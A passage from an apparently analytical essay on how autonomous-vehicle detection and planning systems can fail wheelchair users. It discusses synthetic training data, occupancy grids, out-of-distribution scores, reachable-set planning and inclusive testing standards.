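The largest measured gain comes from *WheelPose* (2024), which used 70,000 computer-generated images of people in wheelchairs against varied backgrounds to retrain a standard model that finds people and their joints. On 2,464 real frames from 84 YouTube videos, the model's average precision for the boxes it draws around people rose from 35.2 to 69.5.

Much of that gain came from drawing better boxes around people the model could already find. The score rose from 71.5 to 90.8 when a box had to overlap the labelled one by at least half, and from 28.5 to 82.8 when it had to overlap by at least three quarters. The original model often drew boxes that left out part of the person's body, which is a milder error than missing the person entirely.

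Distance remained a problem. The score rose from about 3 to 60 for medium-sized figures, but only from 0 to 3 for the smallest, those covering less than about 32 by 32 pixels. A wheelchair user 1.3 metres tall is about 32 pixels high at 40 metres if the car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

The content of the artificial images mattered. When the team retrained the same model on artificial people without wheelchairs, its score on wheelchair users fell to 31.0. Every test image contained a wheelchair user, so the results provide little evidence about whether retraining made the model worse in ordinary street scenes.

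The retrained model did badly on wheelchair users without lower limbs, predicting legs where they would normally be, and it sometimes detected a person in an empty wheelchair. All the artificial wheelchair users in the training images had four limbs and kept their feet on the footrest, so the images left out anyone who pushes off the ground with their feet, including the person who travels backward.

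In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) also measured the effect on other pedestrians. They added wheelchairs and canes to CARLA, a driving simulator, and generated 72,000 images containing 18,803 wheelchair users. They also labelled 383 real images from the internet, which included 264 wheelchair users. They took models already trained on COCO or Cityscapes, trained them further on simulated images, real images or both, and tested them on real images. The table gives the average precision of the models' outlines of people.

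| Further training | Wheelchair users, COCO start | Ordinary pedestrians, COCO start | Wheelchair users, Cityscapes start | Ordinary pedestrians, Cityscapes start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 48.8 | 4.5 | 35.7 |
| Simulated only | 5.1 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Real only | 28.2 | 39.0 | 29.4 | 37.6 |
| Simulated and real | 30.3 | 38.5 | 30.0 | 37.0 |

The real images, though very few, produced most of the gain for wheelchair users. Adding the simulated images raised the score by another 2.1 points in one case and 0.6 in the other.

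When retraining started from the COCO model, detection scores for ordinary pedestrians fell by about ten points. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because the retrained models had to choose between more classes than the original ones. When retraining started from the Cityscapes model, scores for ordinary pedestrians rose slightly, so improving detection of one group does not have to worsen it for the other. Trewin warns that more diverse training data can make some models worse overall, and suggests building specialised models for known groups when this happens. In a car, a separate wheelchair detector could run alongside the main one, but it would need extra computing and produce more false alarms.

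Simulated images alone helped a great deal in *WheelPose* but did a great deal of harm in *X-World*. One likely reason is that the *WheelPose* images were more varied. *WheelPose* randomised backgrounds, lighting and camera angles, whereas all the *X-World* images came from one driving simulator, and a model can learn the look of a simulator along with the people in it. The *WheelPose* model also had an easier task, since it only had to find people.

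*X-World* also tested whether a model trained on some wheelchairs recognises others. In simulation, the score for wheelchair users fell from 38.0 to 26.0 when the test used wheelchair and cane designs that were not in the training data. Models trained on the three chairs in the Montréal dataset may have the same weakness. Canes remained almost undetectable, with scores below 2 on real images. By 2023, a competition that grew out of the project had raised the best cane score only to 8 per cent (Ohn-Bar, 2023, *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots*).

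Some newer claims about synthetic data are much weaker than they look. *Enhancing semantic segmentation for urban accessibility using high-fidelity synthetic data* (Luna Romero, Gouveia and Abreu de Souza, 2026) reports that synthetic data improved a score for labelling pixels from 0.06 to 0.84. But both models were trained and tested on the same synthetic dataset, and the two scores come from different network designs. The comparison therefore measures the difference between the networks and provides no evidence about real streets. The abstract of *SYNTHUA-DT* (Luna Romero, Abreu de Souza and Serpa Andrade, 2025) claims better recognition of mobility-aid users, but the introduction states that the work includes no model training or evaluation. *Study of Diffusion Models for Micromobility Monitoring in Smart Cities* reports a more modest result, with pictures from image generators improving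 the detection of electric scooters by 6 per cent on average.

Moura wants standards that stop developers from substituting synthetic data for better real data. The *X-World* results support this, but real examples are hard to find. *SearchAD* (2026) tests how well search models find images of rare objects in driving data. The best of eight models on wheelchairs had an average precision of 8.67 per cent for them, but only 1.31 per cent for strollers. None of the other models exceeded 2.3 per cent for wheelchairs. A developer with millions of recorded miles may therefore have plenty of footage of wheelchair users but still need people to sift through many irrelevant images to find it.

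Changing the network can also help without new data. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of lidar detectors, CenterPoint scored 46.5 on pedestrians and 0.5 on wheelchairs, while FSDv2 scored 17.1 on wheelchairs using the same dataset.

### Avoiding an object without naming it

Class-agnostic detection is meant to help people who are missing from every training set. The usual tool is an occupancy grid, a map of which parts of the space around the car are filled, which can be built from lidar data.

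1. The software divides the space into cells, perhaps 20 centimetres across.
2. Each laser pulse that returns is evidence that the cell where it bounced is filled and that the cells it crossed on the way are empty.
3. The software combines this evidence over successive scans.
4. It removes the road surface and groups neighbouring filled cells into objects.
5. It compares the groups from one scan to the next to measure how fast each is moving.
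6. The planner steers or brakes to avoid the filled cells and the cells that moving objects will soon fill.

The third step is another use of Bayes' rule. Suppose a cell starts with even odds of being filled, and each return from it multiplies the odds by 7/3. After three returns the odds are

$$1 \times \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7$$

which is a probability of about 0.93. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the cell contains a wheelchair, a cardboard costume or a bicycle.

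This suits the wheelchair user moving backward, because a group of filled cells has no front or back. The software measures that the group is approaching the lane at one metre per second and has no learned heading that could conflict with that measurement.

The closest measured evidence is that Ma and colleagues' lidar detector located a high share of people when its class labels were ignored. But that detector was trained on labelled examples of people, so the result does not test a grid that has learned nothing about them.

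A class-agnostic system needs to detect an object and use its measured speed to predict its movement. Uber's software assumed that objects it classed as "other" would stay still. Class-agnostic systems also have trouble with people who have not moved yet, because a person waiting at the kerb, who might enter the road, may fill similar grid cells to a post.

Someone lying in the road is the hardest case for the grid. A body on its side might be 25 centimetres high. At 50 metres, laser beams separated by 0.2 degrees are about 17 centimetres apart, so only one or two hit it. The software also has to decide which returns come from the road. If it misjudges the road's slope by half a percentage point, its estimate of the road's height at 50 metres will be off by 25 centimetres, which is enough for it to mistake the person for road.

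At 20 metres the same slope error amounts to only 10 centimetres, and three or four beams hit the body. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 21 metres to stop if it starts braking after half a second and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared, so it might react only just in time. At 100 kilometres per hour it needs about 69 metres and would hit the person.

#### The plastic bag

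The standard objection to class-agnostic detection is that many objects on the road are harmless. A large plastic bag can fill the same cells of an occupancy grid as a crouching child, and a car that brakes hard for both will sometimes cause a crash.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour brakes at 7 metres per second squared for a bag. A second car is following 15 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at about 32 kilometres per hour.

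Braking early and gently is far less disruptive. If the first car slows to 30 kilometres per hour at 2 metres per second squared, holds that speed for three seconds and accelerates again at the same rate, it loses a little over two seconds, and the driver behind has plenty of time to respond. The disruption from a false alarm therefore depends mostly on how late the car reacts, so a car that detects unknown objects from far away can reasonably slow down for many bags.

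Identifying objects is still useful because it lets the car drop its caution around harmless ones. A camera can often recognise a bag as the car gets closer, and a bag blowing in the wind does not move like a person. It is safer for the car to be cautious around anything in the occupancy grid until the classifier has strong evidence that the object is harmless. A person under a blanket remains a problem, since the classifier may label them as cloth with high confidence.

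### Slowing down for the unfamiliar

A detector can give a high confidence score even to something unlike its training data. Researchers have developed many ways to identify such inputs, and one of the simplest uses numbers the detector already produces.

Before it reports a confidence score, the detector computes a raw output *z* for each class. The usual conversion, called softmax, compares each output with the others:

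$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

This reveals how far one class is ahead of the rest, but not whether the detector found good evidence for any of them. An energy score keeps that information by adding the exponentials instead of comparing them:

$$S = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A low *S* means the detector responded weakly to every class. Researchers call the negative of *S* the energy. The example below uses invented outputs for two boxes.

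| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Vehicle | Background | Confidence | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walker | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.996 | 9.0 |
| Person in a box costume | 1 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0.980 | 1.0 |

The two have almost the same confidence, but with a threshold of 5 on *S*, the software would accept the first and flag the second as unfamiliar.

The car's response matters as much as the score. SMIRK, the emergency braking system described earlier, rejects unfamiliar input and so does not brake for it. A driverless car should instead keep the detection box, leave more room around it and slow down. Waymo says its cars do something close to this when they encounter a group of people dancing in dinosaur costumes.

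Researchers often set the threshold to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar objects, then report what share of familiar ones it flags by mistake. Suppose a robotaxi passes ten people a minute and wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, or one every two minutes. If it averages 15 miles per hour and meets one wheelchair user per 460 miles of city driving, as guessed earlier, it would raise about 900 false flags for each wheelchair user it met.

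If each flag causes only the gentle slowdown described above, the total delay is about 35 minutes in 31 hours of driving, or less than 2 per cent. If each flag caused a full stop, people would be unwilling to ride in the car. The method is therefore much more practical for triggering mild caution than for triggering emergency stops.

Public benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar objects mostly use animals, boxes and other things on the road. A good result on them would not show that a detector flags wheelchair users, who share many features with ordinary pedestrians. To test that, developers would have to train a detector on images without wheelchair users, run it on images that contain them and count how many it flags.

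The check would miss some atypical pedestrians in any case. If the detector draws no box around someone lying in the road, the check has nothing to score. A wrong label also passes if the model assigns it with high confidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that their models often confused wheelchairs with bicycles and other two-wheeled vehicles. The check would also miss someone who looks familiar but moves in an unfamiliar way.

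### Planning for everywhere a person could go

Many trajectory predictors produce several possible paths, each with a probability, which helps when a pedestrian might go either left or right. But a model trained on few examples of people rolling backward may still omit that path or assign it a probability too low to affect the planner's output.

A planner can avoid this by working with the reachable set, which is every place the person could physically get to within a given time. Computing this set requires the person's position, speed and an upper limit on their acceleration, but not which way they are facing or what they intend.

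Take a wheelchair user waiting with her back to the road, half a metre from the kerb edge, where the kerb is lowered. An approaching car will pass 1.5 metres out from the kerb, so she would have to roll 2 metres to get into its path. If she can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared, the farthest she can travel in *t* seconds from a standing start is

$$d(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times t^2$$

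which reaches 2 metres after 2 seconds.

The car is safe around a woman in a wheelchair if, at every moment, it can either stop before it reaches her or get past before she could enter its path. Suppose it starts to brake after 0.3 seconds and decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. To get past, it must travel the distance to her plus 6 metres, to allow for its own length and the width of the wheelchair.

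| Car's speed | Distance it needs to stop | Farthest point from which it can get past in 2 seconds | Is one option always open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.4 m | 10.7 m | Yes |
| 40 km/h | 15.7 m | 16.2 m | Yes |
| 50 km/h | 23.5 m | 21.8 m | No |

At 50 kilometres per hour, there is a 1.7-metre stretch in which the car is too close to stop and too far away to get past the wheelchair user in time. If she set off then, the car might hit her. The planner should therefore slow the car to 40 kilometres per hour before it gets there, which adds very little time to the trip. A planner that considered only her most likely path would predict that she will wait or roll away from the road, and would pass her at 50.

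The result depends heavily on the assumed limit. If she uses a powered wheelchair that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, she can reach the car's path in 1.4 seconds, and even 40 kilometres per hour is too fast. The reachable set guarantees safety only for people who stay within the limits the developer chose, and only if the car has detected and correctly located them. It doesn't protect someone hidden behind a van unless the planner also accounts for the possibility that a person is there. A developer who took the limits only from people in manual wheelchairs might set them too low for powered ones.

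#### When the car will not move

The same rule can leave a car stuck. Suppose the car has stopped one metre short of the wheelchair user to let her cross, but she is waiting for a friend. To get past her, the car must travel 7 metres, which takes 2.6 seconds when accelerating at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared. She could reach its path in 2 seconds, so under a strict rule the car cannot leave until she moves away.

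This problem is worse on busy pavements, where someone standing right at the kerb can step in front of a car in about a second. If the car has one second instead of two, no speed satisfies the rule, so it could not pass anyone standing there.

A planner can use a weaker rule that only requires the car to have stopped by the time a person could touch it. The car could then pass the wheelchair user at about 30 kilometres per hour and the person at the kerb at about 13. It could also creep forward from a standstill, because at that speed it can stop almost at once. But a robotaxi that slowed to 13 kilometres per hour for everyone at the kerb would still be far slower than other traffic on a crowded street.

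A stationary vehicle can also endanger people. In 2019, Starship Technologies paused its delivery robots at the University of Pittsburgh within days of launching them. Zhang and colleagues recount that a robot waiting to cross the street had reportedly blocked a kerb ramp, forcing a doctoral student in a wheelchair to wait in moving traffic. A planner that treats every stop as safe would not detect this danger.

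For an automated vehicle to get through a city at a normal speed, developers have to shrink the reachable set by assuming that people will not do everything they physically can. Limiting how sharply someone can accelerate is less risky than assuming that people set off in the direction they face, because the acceleration limit is physical and can be measured, while the assumption about direction would again exclude the wheelchair user moving backward. A reasonable compromise is to use the full set near crossings and lowered kerbs, where wheelchair users are most likely to enter the road, and a smaller one elsewhere. This would work less well for people who travel in the road because the pavement is impassable.

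### Testing with disabled people

None of these methods identifies the groups its designers overlooked. Moura argues that developers should involve disabled people from the start, including those without technical credentials. He also calls for crash dummies that accurately represent disabled people and for tests of situations that put them at particular risk, such as when wheelchair users have to travel in the road because the pavement is damaged, covered in snow or has no lowered kerb.

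Trewin suggests that designers begin by asking whose data would look unusual to a model trained on typical cases. She recommends including those people in development and testing, then publishing whether disabled people took part, what the fairness tests found and which groups the system is known to serve badly. A robotaxi company could publish this information without revealing its software.

*WheelPose* measured, on a small scale, what such involvement can add. The team asked 13 wheelchair users to rate how easy each artificial movement would be and how often they would make it. Removing the lowest-rated tenth of the movements raised the detection score from 68.95 to 69.36, while removing a random tenth left it at 68.97. Scores for a similar model varied by about 0.2 between training runs, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

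Two participants with amputations told the team that the artificial figures should be able to have missing limbs. The retrained model made errors on wheelchair users without lower limbs, which the team could have predicted if it had consulted these participants before generating the images.

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case covering the whole vehicle, where developers can record this kind of evidence. They have to address each hazard, road user and condition the standard lists, or explain why it does not apply. The standard also calls for independent assessment and continued updates to the case as developers learn from vehicles in service. It does not prescribe particular road tests or set a maximum miss rate.

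That flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer. In a safety case, the developer could cite a low miss rate for all pedestrians without revealing a high one for wheelchair users. Moura wants disabled people to audit the algorithms alongside outside experts, and an auditor who uses a wheelchair would probably ask for the miss rate for wheelchair users. He adds that the people harmed by bias should not have to prove it, so the developer would have to produce that rate before the cars went into service.
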